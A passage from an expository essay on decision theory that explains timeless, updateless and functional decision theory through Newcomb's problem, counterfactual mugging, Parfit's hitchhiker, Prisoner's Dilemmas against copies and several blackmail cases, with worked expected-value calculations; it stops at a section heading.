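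For Yudkowsky, the diagram organises a person's beliefs, and uncertainty about the product of two numbers follows the same rules of dependence as uncertainty about a cause. He can therefore draw an arrow from a piece of arithmetic to a screen on Neptune without claiming that numbers exist somewhere and act on machines. Someone who could see every consequence of her beliefs wouldn't need a node for the arithmetic.

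To calculate expected utility, a decision theory needs probabilities for the possible answers to a calculation such as 678 × 987, whatever else we think about the nature of probability. Some statisticians would object that the product is a fixed number, so it makes no sense to give it a probability. Yudkowsky replies with a choice between two gambles. In one, you die if the product is 669,186, which is the correct answer. In the other, you die unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. Anyone who hasn't done the multiplication should gamble on the product, since you would die in the coin gamble 15 times out of 16. By offering someone many such choices, we could find out how likely she thinks each answer is.

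Yudkowsky uses "computation" to mean something more specific than an algorithm. "Multiply by X" is an algorithm, and its output depends on the numbers someone puts into it. Multiplying 678 by 987 is a computation, and its output is the same wherever it runs. Two calculators with the same multiplication algorithm will show different results if people type in different numbers. Likewise, two people who both maximise expected utility may choose differently because they know or want different things. A single node can represent both their choices only if the differences between them don't affect the output.

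### The agent's own choice as a node

Pearl treats an intervention as something that comes from outside the diagram. But real decisions have causes, and Yudkowsky points out that scientists already take this into account. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether wet sidewalks cause rain. If she wets the sidewalk whenever she feels like it, she may wait until the rain stops, and her results will show a correlation that the wet sidewalk didn't cause. She would do better to toss a coin to decide when to wet it. Medical researchers likewise use coins or random-number programs to assign patients to treatments, because their own choices might depend on something that also affects the patients' health.

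Someone's choice can also be the output of a computation that runs in more than one place. Yudkowsky's example is Andy, whose mind runs on a computer that others can copy exactly. At 7am the predictor copies Andy and his surroundings, runs the copy, and sees which boxes it takes. It then fills box B only if the copy took one box. Andy himself chooses at 8am. He and the copy hear the same recorded statement that box B is already full or already empty.

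The diagram has these arrows:

- Andy's state at 7am affects both the copy's choice and Andy's choice at 8am.
- A computation node, which stands for the unknown output of Andy's deliberation, also affects both choices.
- The copy's choice affects the contents of box B.
- Andy's choice and the contents of box B together determine how much money he gets.

Someone who has examined Andy's state at 7am but hasn't worked out what he will do is in the same position as the person who inspected the calculators. She doesn't know what Andy or the copy will choose, but she knows they will choose the same thing.

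Causal theorists would agree with her about Andy. Yudkowsky imagines one of them, Bob, who watches a thousand games in which the predictor is always right. When Bob sees another player take only box B, he expects the box to be full. But on his own turn, he cuts the arrows leading into his act in the causal diagram and treats the contents of the box as independent of it. Yudkowsky objects that Bob has switched to a diagram that would have failed to predict the games he watched. If the predictor has run a copy of him, Bob must also imagine the same computation giving two different outputs, which is like imagining that 678 × 987 equals 669,186 in one place and 669,168 in another.

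Bob can defend his forecasts. He uses one diagram to predict what will happen and modifies it to work out what his act would cause, as Pearl's method prescribes. But to evaluate his options, he has to suppose something he knows to be impossible, and Yudkowsky thinks a good decision theory should avoid this.

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* condenses the alternative into a short procedure:

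1. Draw a causal diagram that includes nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations.
2. Condition on what you know about the starting state of your own decision computation.
3. For each available act, set the node for that computation to the act and calculate the expected utility. Choose the act with the highest value.

If *N* is the output of the agent's own decision computation, the value of an act *a* is

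T(a) = Σ u(x) · P(x | do(N = a))

where all the probabilities take account of what the agent knew in step 2. CDT's formula has the same form, but there the intervention is on the physical act.

Step 2 matters because genes, upbringing and mood all affect which computation a person runs. Once the agent knows enough about its starting state, these influences give it no further information about its output, just as knowing which factory made a calculator gives no further information to someone who has fully inspected it. The agent can then treat its output as something it chooses.

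The formula also refers to itself, because the agent must ask what would follow if "this computation" returned a particular act. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* suggests using a method from Kurt Gödel's work in logic that lets a program contain a description of itself. The program assumes each possible output in turn and works out the consequences. It doesn't need to run itself to find out what it will choose, which would cause an endless loop.

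### Newcomb's problem and the chewing gum

If the node is set to "take only box B", the copy takes one box, the predictor fills box B, and Andy receives $1,000,000. If the node is set to "take both boxes", the copy takes both, the predictor leaves box B empty, and Andy receives $1,000. Under TDT, Andy therefore takes only box B.

If the predictor is slightly unreliable, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the computation node to the prediction and gives the arrow a probability of error. The expected values then match EDT's, so Andy still takes only box B.

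TDT and EDT differ on the chewing gum problem. Yudkowsky asks how chewing could remain a sign of the abscess gene once everyone has read the research. If everyone reasoned causally, or reasoned evidentially after noticing their cravings, they would all chew, so chewing would no longer indicate who had the gene.

He therefore imagines a population in which the gene affects how people decide. People without the gene run a computation *E*, which follows a simple evidential rule and returns "avoid gum". Carriers run another computation, *X*, which returns "chew gum". In the diagram, arrows run from the gene, *E* and *X* to the act, and from the gene and the act to abscesses. No arrow runs from the gene to *E* or *X*, because the gene affects which computation a person runs but not what that computation returns. A factory can likewise determine whether a calculator multiplies or divides, but not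 what 678 × 987 is.

Everyone who chews gum in this population has the gene, and everyone who abstains lacks it. By the death rates given earlier, 89% of chewers die, compared with 11% of abstainers, so a simple evidential agent would abstain. But if *X* returned "avoid gum" instead, the carriers would still have the gene, and their death rate would rise from 89% to 99%. An agent who knows that it runs *X* should therefore chew.

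More generally, setting the computation node doesn't change the probability of having the gene, so chewing gum lowers the risk of death, as it does under CDT. The case is even easier when the agent has an ordinary craving, because the agent can notice the craving and condition on it in step 2.

In Yudkowsky's analysis, the evidential agent makes a mistake much like Bob's. She thinks, "If I avoided gum, I probably wouldn't have the gene." She imagines her choice changing while every other carrier still chews, even though they all run the same computation. If they all avoided gum, avoiding it would no longer be a sign of good health.

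This part of the paper is less complete than its treatment of Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky describes what an agent in this population should believe, but doesn't run the decision procedure for it. He doesn't explain which node an agent should set if it doesn't know whether it is running *E* or *X*.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

TDT also gives an unusual answer in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, credits the discovery of the game to Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation in 1950, and its name to Albert Tucker. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. One version, from the discussion below *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, gives each player these payoffs:

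| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| Defect | 6 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other player cooperates. If a causal agent treats *p* as the same whether it cooperates or defects, cooperating is worth 5*p* and defecting is worth 6*p* + (1 − *p*), or 5*p* + 1. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of *p*, just as two-boxing was always better by $1,000. The causal agent therefore defects even against an exact copy of itself, and both receive 1.

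Under TDT, a single computation node determines what both the agent and the copy do. Each receives 5 if the node is set to "cooperate" and 1 if it is set to "defect", so the agent cooperates. The abstract of Yudkowsky's 2010 paper states this result, but the paper never shows the reasoning step by step.

The agent doesn't have to be certain that it faces a copy. Suppose the other player runs the same computation with probability *r*, and otherwise cooperates with probability *c* whatever the agent does. Then:

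- Cooperate: 5*r* + 5*c*(1 − *r*)
- Defect: *r* + (5*c* + 1)(1 − *r*) = 1 + 5*c*(1 − *r*)

Whatever the value of *c*, cooperating is better when 5*r* > 1, which means the chance that the other player runs the same computation is more than 20%.

The idea of cooperating with someone who reasons as you do is older than TDT. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called it superrationality, and returned to it in another column, *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1983). He also applied it to the hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union, and suggested that the way out might begin with each person's "recognition of our own typicality".

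Demski and other contributors to the AI alignment website Alignment Forum note that Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality. He explained it through examples in which players of a symmetric game reason as if they controlled each other's choices. He accepted that economists used "rational" for a kind of reasoning that leads to defection, so he called his own kind "superrational".

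Yudkowsky's diagrams justify an agent in reasoning as if it controlled another player's choice only when both choices depend on the same computation node. The two players' payoffs need not be symmetric. The condition also covers Newcomb's problem, where the predictor isn't playing the same game as the agent. It rules out cooperating with a program that always defects, even if that program faces the same payoffs.

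Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, defended a related view in his book *Good and Real* (2006). He argued that it can make sense to act for the sake of something that the act doesn't cause, and that one should therefore take only box B. Yudkowsky cites the book in a footnote, as one of several alternatives to CDT and EDT, but doesn't discuss its arguments.

### An answer to Nozick

Nozick asked one-boxers why they follow the evidence in Newcomb's problem but not in cases like the chewing gum problem. One answer is that, in the diagrams, arrows lead from the agent's computation to the prediction and from the prediction to box B, but none lead from the computation to the gene. Setting the computation's output therefore affects the probability that box B is full, but not the probability that the agent has the gene.

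Yudkowsky devised Newcomb's Soda, which uses the same sums of money as Newcomb's problem but has the structure of the chewing-gum case. Volunteers in a trial drink one of two sodas, which the researchers assign at random. The chocolate soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the vanilla soda does the same for vanilla. The volunteers then choose one of the two ice creams to eat. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda receives $1,000,000 after the trial, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Among past volunteers, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

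| | Eat chocolate | Eat vanilla |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| CDT and TDT | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Under EDT, choosing chocolate is evidence that the volunteer was assigned the soda that comes with the million. Under TDT, the volunteer's computation doesn't affect which soda the researchers assigned, so the chance of the million stays at 50% and the volunteer eats vanilla for the extra $1,000.

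Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. One took both boxes and chose vanilla. The other three took one box and chose vanilla, although one of them said chocolate at first. Four friends are far too few to show how people in general reason, but the combination of one box and vanilla fits TDT and neither of the older theories.

Their answers also count against Nozick's 1993 suggestion that people weigh causal and evidential value together, and take one box because the evidential difference is so large. The evidential difference in Newcomb's Soda is almost as large, yet these people ignored it.

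Neal's statistical predictors are harder to classify. Such a predictor watches a sample of Italians choose, then forecasts another Italian's choice from her nationality alone, without examining her reasoning. If nobody in the sample ran the same computation as she does, nothing seems to connect that computation to the contents of her box, and under TDT she should take both boxes. If some of them did run it, its output influenced their choices, and through them the forecast, so her decision depends on how many reasoned as she does.

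### Determining the past without changing it

A causal theorist will object that none of this changes what is in the box. Yudkowsky agrees, and his explanation of why that doesn't matter makes the theory "timeless".

When we say that an egg has changed, we compare its state at 7am with its state at 8am, but next Tuesday has no earlier version to compare it with. The future happens in only one way, so nobody can change it any more than they can change the past. When people talk about changing the future, they usually mean that their predictions have changed. For example, someone expects to fail, works harder, and then expects to succeed.

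Still, people's decisions can determine the future. Yudkowsky contrasts our world with one in which an alien author has written a novel and uses hidden machinery to make history follow it. If someone departs from the plot, the machinery forces events back to it, so people's decisions make no difference to how things turn out. Our world has no such machinery, as far as we know. Even if physics fixes everything that happens, people's deliberations are part of the physical process that leads to the outcome.

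He thinks about the prediction in the same way. One computation runs in the copy and then in Andy, and its output determines what each of them does. The contents of box B depend on that output, but they never change, and Andy's choice at 8am doesn't send anything back to 7am.

In Martin Gardner's version of Newcomb's problem, box B is transparent and contains a large number. The agent receives $1,000,000 if the number is prime, but cannot test whether it is. The predictor chose a prime number only if it expected the agent to take only box B. Gardner thought it obvious that no act of will could turn a composite number into a prime. Yudkowsky accepts this, but says that nobody can change their own decision in that sense either, because whether the number is prime and what the agent will choose are both results of fixed computations.

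This answers the argument that we should ignore whatever we cannot change. But a causal theorist can make the same argument without mentioning change, by saying that an act determines only what it causes, and Andy's act at 8am doesn't cause the copy's choice. So Yudkowsky needs a further reason to think that Andy should evaluate the output of his computation and not just the act.

One of his reasons is that a timeless agent can test her predictions by trying the option she would normally reject, and she will get the result she predicted. By contrast, a causal agent who expects box B to be empty predicts that taking only box B would bring him nothing, but if he tries it once out of curiosity, he will find a million dollars. An evidential agent without the gene predicts frequent abscesses if she chews gum, but after a few months of chewing she finds that she has very few.

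Yudkowsky acknowledges that a causal theorist would propose a different test, in which an outside force that the predictor didn't foresee pushes the button for "only box B". The agent would then find the box empty, as the causal theorist predicted. This test changes only the physical act, whereas the first changes the agent's decision. The tests can't settle the dispute, because choosing between them requires already having decided which of these changes matters.

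He has a better case about predicting the result of the act that the agent does choose. Suppose the predictor has filled box B on 63 of the last 100 occasions. A causal agent who knows only this, and who treats his act as independent of the prediction, gives a 63% chance to a full box. He would press a third button that takes both boxes and also bets $100, at a payout of $500, that box B is full, because he expects to gain $215 from the bet. But the predictor will have foreseen that he would take both boxes, so the box is empty and he loses his $100. To avoid this, he has to take account of what he is about to do before he calculates. A TDT agent does this automatically, because each setting of the node also sets the matching prediction.

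### What the theory leaves open

Yudkowsky's paper doesn't contain a complete formal algorithm. He describes the core of the procedure in words and says he will add further steps related to ratifiability, but the paper ends without them. The formula in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* is more explicit, though it takes the causal diagram as given.

The agent also needs prior probabilities for the outputs of computations it hasn't run. In the calculator example these were easy to assign, because someone had narrowed the answer to two numbers. The paper gives no general method for assigning them, which Yudkowsky regards as a separate problem from the decision procedure. He says that "ask a human mathematician" will do for now.

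Finding the diagram is a larger difficulty. Newcomb's problem and the chewing-gum case specify what causes what, but an agent in the real world would have to work this out. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* admits that the theory doesn't fully explain how to include in the diagram computations that depend on one another, or that reason about one another without simulating every detail. TDT's verdicts depend on the diagram's arrows, so two people who disagree about whether a computation influences some fact can both follow TDT and make different choices.

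Causal diagrams may be the wrong tool for this job. Suppose *A* causes *B*, *B* causes *C*, and *C* causes *D*, with some chance involved at each step. Knowing *A* then leaves us uncertain about *D*, and learning *B* or *C* gives us more information about *D*. But if *A* logically implies *B*, *B* implies *C*, and *C* implies *D*, anyone who knows *A* and can follow the proof already knows *D*. Yudkowsky concedes that diagrams designed for physical causes that involve chance are poorly suited to representing mathematical proofs.

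The treatment of imperfect predictors has the same weakness. Yudkowsky draws the arrow from the agent's computation to the forecast because changing the computation would have changed the forecast, while changing the forecast wouldn't have changed the computation. He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and expects to abandon it if it leads to absurd results.

The theory also has trouble with agents who respond to one another's methods. A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with two AIs that follow TDT and cannot modify themselves, and a third AI that you design. The TDT players know how your AI works. Each is equally likely to face the other or your AI, and doesn't know which.

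If you submit a causal AI, each TDT player expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Both TDT players cooperate, and your AI defects and receives 6. If you submit an AI that follows TDT, everyone cooperates and it receives 5. So you do better by submitting the causal AI, even if you follow TDT yourself.

Yudkowsky replied that the original theory covers cases where others respond to what an agent chooses, not to how its choice depends on theirs. He also suggested that the TDT players might defect against anyone who submitted a causal AI, which would remove the incentive to submit one. But then each side would be trying to influence the other by settling its strategy first, and he had no general account of which side counts as going first when neither acts earlier in time.

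Another difficulty is that the agent conditions on what it has already learned. In counterfactual mugging, this leads a timeless agent to refuse to make a payment that it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. In 2009, Yudkowsky already thought that Vladimir Nesov and Wei Dai might have solved one of TDT's open problems with their updateless decision theory.

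## Choosing a policy instead of an act

A timeless agent conditions on what it has observed. This is usually harmless, but it hurts the agent when someone has already acted on a forecast of what the agent would do after a particular observation. An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) instead chooses a policy, which assigns an act to every observation it might make, and evaluates that policy as though it had not yet observed anything.

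### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the community rationality blog LessWrong, introduced the problem that prompted this change. A predictor who never lies tells you that he tossed a fair coin and it landed tails, and he asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given you $10,000, but only if he predicted that you would pay on tails. You did not know about this arrangement before the toss, and you will never meet him again.

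Before the toss, the two policies are worth:

- Pay if asked: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
- Refuse if asked: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

Once you learn that the coin landed tails, you assign heads a probability of zero, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. Causal and evidential agents both refuse, because paying neither causes a gain nor is evidence of one. A timeless agent that conditions on the toss also refuses. Setting its computation node to "pay" changes what the predictor would forecast, but the agent gains from that forecast only if the coin lands heads, which it has ruled out.

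The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes TDT's answer as undefined, and reports Yudkowsky's view that an agent should pay if it will face the offer repeatedly. Nesov's version excludes repetition. One-boxers in Newcomb's problem can point to the million dollars they usually receive, but someone who pays Nesov's predictor knows while paying that they gain nothing. Nesov also supposes that the coin is deterministic, so nobody can defend paying by saying it landed heads in another branch of a quantum universe.

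If you had known about the offer in advance, you could have signed a contract to give a third party $1,000 unless you paid the $100. Nesov asks whether you should pay without such a contract. One reader thought you should, and imagined the predictor announcing that the coin had landed heads but that you would get nothing because you would have refused to pay on tails. You would then wish you were someone who pays on tails, which requires paying when tails comes up. Another reader objected that the coin has already landed, so the two results are no longer equally likely. Both readers calculate correctly, but they disagree about whether to use the probabilities from before the toss or after it.

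The same discussion includes a more ordinary case. A company sells 100 lottery tickets at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. Buyers have scratched 98 losing tickets by the time the company comes to your house. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one of the last two tickets for you, and it loses. Readers who replied thought you would owe Bob his $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you still live next to Bob and may want similar favours from him later, so this case is a poor test of whether to pay a stranger you will never see again.

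In a symmetric version of the mugging, the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always refuses gets nothing, and someone who always pays gains $9,900 for certain. This looks like a strong argument for ignoring the toss, but an agent could have a reason to pay without ignoring it. If the agent knows that it will decide the same way on heads and tails, its actual decision also settles what it would have done on the other side. That reason is weaker if the predictor asks for $100 on heads and $200 on tails, since an agent might pay the smaller sum and refuse the larger.

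### Parfit's hitchhiker and transparent boxes

People who would refuse Nesov's predictor may still want to pay in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man dying in the desert. She will take him to the city if he agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and give it to her. She can't enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. *Functional Decision Theory* sets the value of his life at $1,000,000.

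Once he reaches the city, a causal agent keeps the money, because paying can't affect a rescue that has already happened. An evidential agent keeps it too, since he already knows he is safe. If either of them can foresee this in the desert, he can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave him there. Counting death as zero, the two policies are worth:

- Pay on reaching the city: 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010
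- Refuse on reaching the city: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Under TDT, the hitchhiker pays only if he compares his options as though he did not yet know that the driver would take him. The driver's forecast depends on the computation that the hitchhiker will run in the city, so setting its output to "pay" makes a rescue likely. Yudkowsky counted the hitchhiker's dilemma among the problems that TDT solves. But if the hitchhiker also conditions on having reached the city, the rescue is certain whichever output he sets, and paying only loses him $1,000.

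The same difficulty arises in a version of Newcomb's problem that *Functional Decision Theory* takes from Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in box A on seeing both boxes full. Causal and evidential agents who see the million take both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The predictor can foresee this, so such agents almost always find box B empty.

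Suppose that the predictor is 99% accurate and that the agent would take both boxes if she saw that box B was empty. Her policies for full boxes are worth:

- Take only box B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Take both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Subtracting $1,000 from every payoff gives the hitchhiker's figures. Leaving box A corresponds to paying the driver, and finding box B empty corresponds to dying in the desert. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares report that the most common view is that one should take both boxes, while many people would pay the driver. They suggest that people focus on the visible money in one story and the danger of death in the other, and that people also dislike betraying someone who saved their life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. But the point about betrayal also weakens the hitchhiker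 as support for one-boxing. If people approve of paying because one should keep a promise, their approval is little evidence of what a purely selfish agent should do.

Paying is also easier to justify in the hitchhiker problem than in counterfactual mugging, because everyone who pays the driver has received a rescue worth far more than $1,000. Someone could therefore accept paying for a benefit they received because they were going to pay, and still reject paying for a benefit they would have received if a coin had landed differently.

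### Source code, input and output

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) sets out a theory that recommends paying in both cases. Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code *S* and to a string *X* that contains all its memories and sensory data, and it must return a string *Y*. It chooses *Y* by working out what would follow from each string that *S* could return on input *X*.

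Any program that runs *S* on input *X* would receive *Y*. Other programs can depend on the output without running *S*. They might contain different code that always gives the same answers as *S*, or code that always gives the first symbol of *S*'s answer. Dai treats the physical universe as another program, with *S* running somewhere inside it.

The agent may not know which program describes its universe, so its source code contains a list of programs that it cares about, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. It also contains a utility function *U* over their complete histories, E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on. For each possible output, a component that Dai calls "mathematical intuition" estimates how likely the various histories would be. The agent returns the *Y* with the highest value of

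Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, E₃, …) · U(E₁, E₂, E₃, …)

In this procedure, the agent uses *X* only to find where the programs run *S* on that input, and doesn't condition on *X*. If a program never runs *S* on *X* and doesn't otherwise depend on the output, its history is the same for every option, so the agent can ignore that program.

Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. With heads and tails arranged as in Nesov's story, the balances are:

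| Output of *S* on "tails" | Balance after tails | Balance after heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The difference is again $4,950. The agent has received the input "tails", but it still gives the heads run a weight of one half, because its output on "tails" affects the predictor in that run. This assumes the mathematical intuition captures the connection between *S* and the predictor's forecast.

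An agent that follows this procedure still learns from experience. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and the agent must state the probability that the next ball will be red. It scores higher for giving a high probability to the colour that comes up. Suppose the first ball is red. Only draw orders that begin with a red ball give the agent this input, and the second ball is also red in four-ninths of them. The output that maximises its average score is therefore 4/9, the same as an ordinary agent would reach by conditioning on the first draw.

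To pay under Dai's formula, the agent must care about what happens in both runs. Its utility function covers both histories, so paying on tails brings about something it values on heads. Someone who cares only about what happens in the world she actually lives in has a different utility function, and Dai's procedure gives her no reason to adopt the agent's.

### Two copies with different numbers

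In Dai's first version of the theory, the agent chooses the best output for the input it has received, rather than choosing outputs for all inputs together. Dai had assumed that the two methods would produce the same results. *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, his February 2010 post, corrected this assumption.

The example behind the correction involves an agent and its copy, numbered 1 and 2. Each learns its own number and must choose A or B without communicating. Each receives $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match.

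Under the 2009 procedure, copy 1 considers what would follow if *S* returned A on input 1. That depends on what *S* returns on input 2, which is a separate question. Let *r* be the probability that the other copy chooses A. Choosing A is worth $10 × (1 − *r*), and choosing B is worth $10 × *r*. If both copies start with the same *r* below 0.5, both choose A and get nothing. If *r* is exactly 0.5, the options are tied, and copies that break ties alphabetically also both choose A.

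The corrected version, often called UDT 1.1, has each copy compare complete maps from inputs to outputs:

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two maps are tied for best, but both copies run the same search and break the tie the same way. If they select "A on 1, B on 2", each copy looks up its own number, so copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

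One defence of the 2009 version is that the copies could coordinate if its mathematical intuition made copy 1 believe that choosing A leads to different answers, and copy 2 believe the same about choosing B. But this assumes that their beliefs already match a successful plan, and the procedure doesn't explain how the copies would come to have those beliefs. Choosing the whole map avoids this assumption by making the plan part of the decision.

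A commenter on Dai's original post had come close to this idea, proposing that an AI should imagine its creator filling in a giant table with the best output for every possible input, then return the entry for the input it received. Another reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory, because it leaves open how the creator should choose the entries.

### The formula for functional decision theory

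Functional decision theory (FDT) uses TDT's diagrams and handles observations much as UDT does. Soares and Levinstein introduced it to academic readers in a 2020 paper in *The Journal of Philosophy*. FDT relies on subjunctive dependence, the relation between two processes whose results agree because both compute the same function.

*Functional Decision Theory* explains subjunctive dependence with calculators. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her notes depend on it both causally and subjunctively, since she would have written something different if the result had been different. Two distant calculators working on the same sum, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are linked only subjunctively. If both are pink, their colours are only correlated, since buying a green one in Mongolia would not have changed the colour of the one on Neptune.

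An FDT agent has probabilities *P* and a diagram *G* that includes subjunctive dependence as well as causes. When it observes *x*, its decision is the output of its function on the inputs *P*, *G* and *x*. Write V for the utility of the outcome, E for its expected value, ACT for the physical act, OBS for the observation, *N* for TDT's computation node and π for a policy. In this notation, the agent maximises one of the following:

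- EDT: E(V | ACT = a, OBS = x)
- CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- TDT: E(V | do(N = a), OBS = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))
- UDT 1.1: E(V | do(S = π)), after which it performs π(x)

The first three lines restate the earlier formulas with the observation written out. Soares and Levinstein summarize the step away from CDT with the slogan "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

FDT also stops conditioning on "OBS = x" and instead makes *x* an input to the function. An agent who sees two full boxes therefore sets its output for the input "full", not for "empty". But when it imagines taking both boxes, it doesn't assume box B is still full, because the predictor would probably have left it empty, and then the agent would never have received the input "full". In counterfactual mugging, the agent sets its output for "tails" while leaving the probability of heads at 50%, so it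 pays.

The last line of the list sets the outputs for all inputs together. The FDT line sets the output for only one input, so it has the same trouble with the numbered copies as Dai's first version. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT in which agents choose policies. They give the simpler formula because the difference doesn't affect the problems in their paper.

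Soares and Levinstein write the same rule as a sum. If *s* is a state of the world and *o*[*a*, *s*] is the outcome of act *a* in that state, then

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(fdt(P, G) = a)) · u(o[a, s])

This formula differs from their formula for CDT only inside the "do". Both papers take the diagram as given. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

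In Yudkowsky's chewing gum problem, an agent may not know which of two computations it is running. *Functional Decision Theory* fills this gap in his treatment by addressing the same difficulty in the smoking lesion problem. People with the lesion run one decision function and people without it run another, and a smoker can't tell by introspection which she runs. Her program can still refer to whichever function is doing the calculation. Let *p* be her probability of having the lesion. If she has the lesion, setting that function's output to "smoke" leaves *p* unchanged and adds *p* × $1,000 to her expected utility, so she smokes.

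Yudkowsky and Soares don't put much weight on this success. They call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused", for much the same reasons behind Yudkowsky's doubts about the chewing-gum correlation. They recommend that philosophers drop it and test EDT with blackmail problems instead.

### Blackmail

In XOR Blackmail, the letter demanding $1,000 arrives only if the house is sound and the woman will pay, or if it has termites and she will refuse. Let *t* be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. If the predictor never errs, her expected losses are:

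- Pay on receiving the letter: *t* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *t*) × $1,000
- Refuse on receiving the letter: *t* × $1,000,000

Her policy affects whether she receives the letter but not whether she has termites. If she would pay, she receives it whenever the house is sound, and loses $1,000 each time. If she would refuse, she receives it only when she has termites, and it costs her nothing beyond the termite damage. Refusing saves (1 − *t*) × $1,000 on average. An FDT agent makes this comparison even after receiving the letter, so she refuses, whereas an evidential agent pays.

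*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) called the original version Evidential Blackmail and gave it higher stakes. An AI that trades shares gives a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has read its source code uses the same rule to decide whether to send it a demand for $100 million. On average, an agent that would pay loses 0.004 × $150 million + 0.996 × $100 million, or $100.2 million, while an agent that would refuse loses $0.6 million.

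An evidential agent who could choose a policy before any letter arrived would also refuse to pay, because her willingness to pay is no evidence of termites until the letter connects the two. She pays because she conditions on the letter. An agent that followed the TDT line in the list above would pay for the same reason. It would set its output to "pay", condition on having received the letter, and conclude that the house must be sound.

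Causal agents also refuse to pay, but they differ from FDT agents about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the letter has come and the house has termites. A causal agent thinks that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and still have had termites, so the predictor would have been wrong. An FDT agent thinks that if she had been going to pay, the predictor would not have sent the letter.

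CDT and FDT disagree about a second case in *Functional Decision Theory*, Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She writes a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running she can't stop it herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. When the demand arrives, causal and evidential agents both pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000, which makes them attractive targets. An FDT agent would refuse, so a perfect predictor never blackmails such an agent.

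Suppose the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, and starts the program against someone who will refuse with probability *e*. A policy of refusing then costs *e* × $1,000,000 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000, so the FDT agent refuses whenever *e* is below 0.1%. At 0.09%, for example, refusing costs an average of $900. But when the blackmailer does make this mistake, the agent lets the program publish even though she knows that it is running and that $1,000 would stop it. The Bomb case is an objection based on this feature of the theory.

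### Why choosing policies is not enough

A causal agent can see the advantage of a good policy and may rewrite its own code to follow it. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether this would make a new decision theory unnecessary. They consider a causal agent that will soon face an exact copy of itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays each 1. Before the copying, the agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because the change will cause its copy to cooperate too. If it waits until after the copying, it sees no reason to make the change, even though its preferences are the same, because rewriting itself would no longer affect the copy.

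This leaves the agent vulnerable to anyone who obtained its original code. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail case, a researcher with that code can release a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent could rewrite itself to refuse before he decides, but he will base his prediction on the old code. By the agent's causal reasoning, rewriting itself now can't affect what he concludes from that code, so it doesn't. If it is certain that he will predict payment, it might even spend up to $49 million to stop someone else from making the change, since it expects to need the option of paying.

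An updateless agent reasons that the researcher is working out the output of the same algorithm the agent is running. If that algorithm rewrites itself to refuse, the researcher will foresee this from the original code and won't release the virus. The agent therefore needs both of UDT's main ideas, which are to choose a policy and to count every effect of its algorithm's output, including effects on people who only reason about the algorithm.

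Philosophers reached parts of this independently. David Gauthier argued in 1994 for judging decisions by the overall policies they belong to. Christopher Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Dai's in 2010, based on what an agent would have bound itself to do. Soares and Fallenstein credit Wolfgang Spohn with discovering, independently of Yudkowsky, that the agent should consider different outputs of its algorithm. Spohn presented his theory as a form of CDT, though an unusual one that recommends taking only box B.

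### How far back to go

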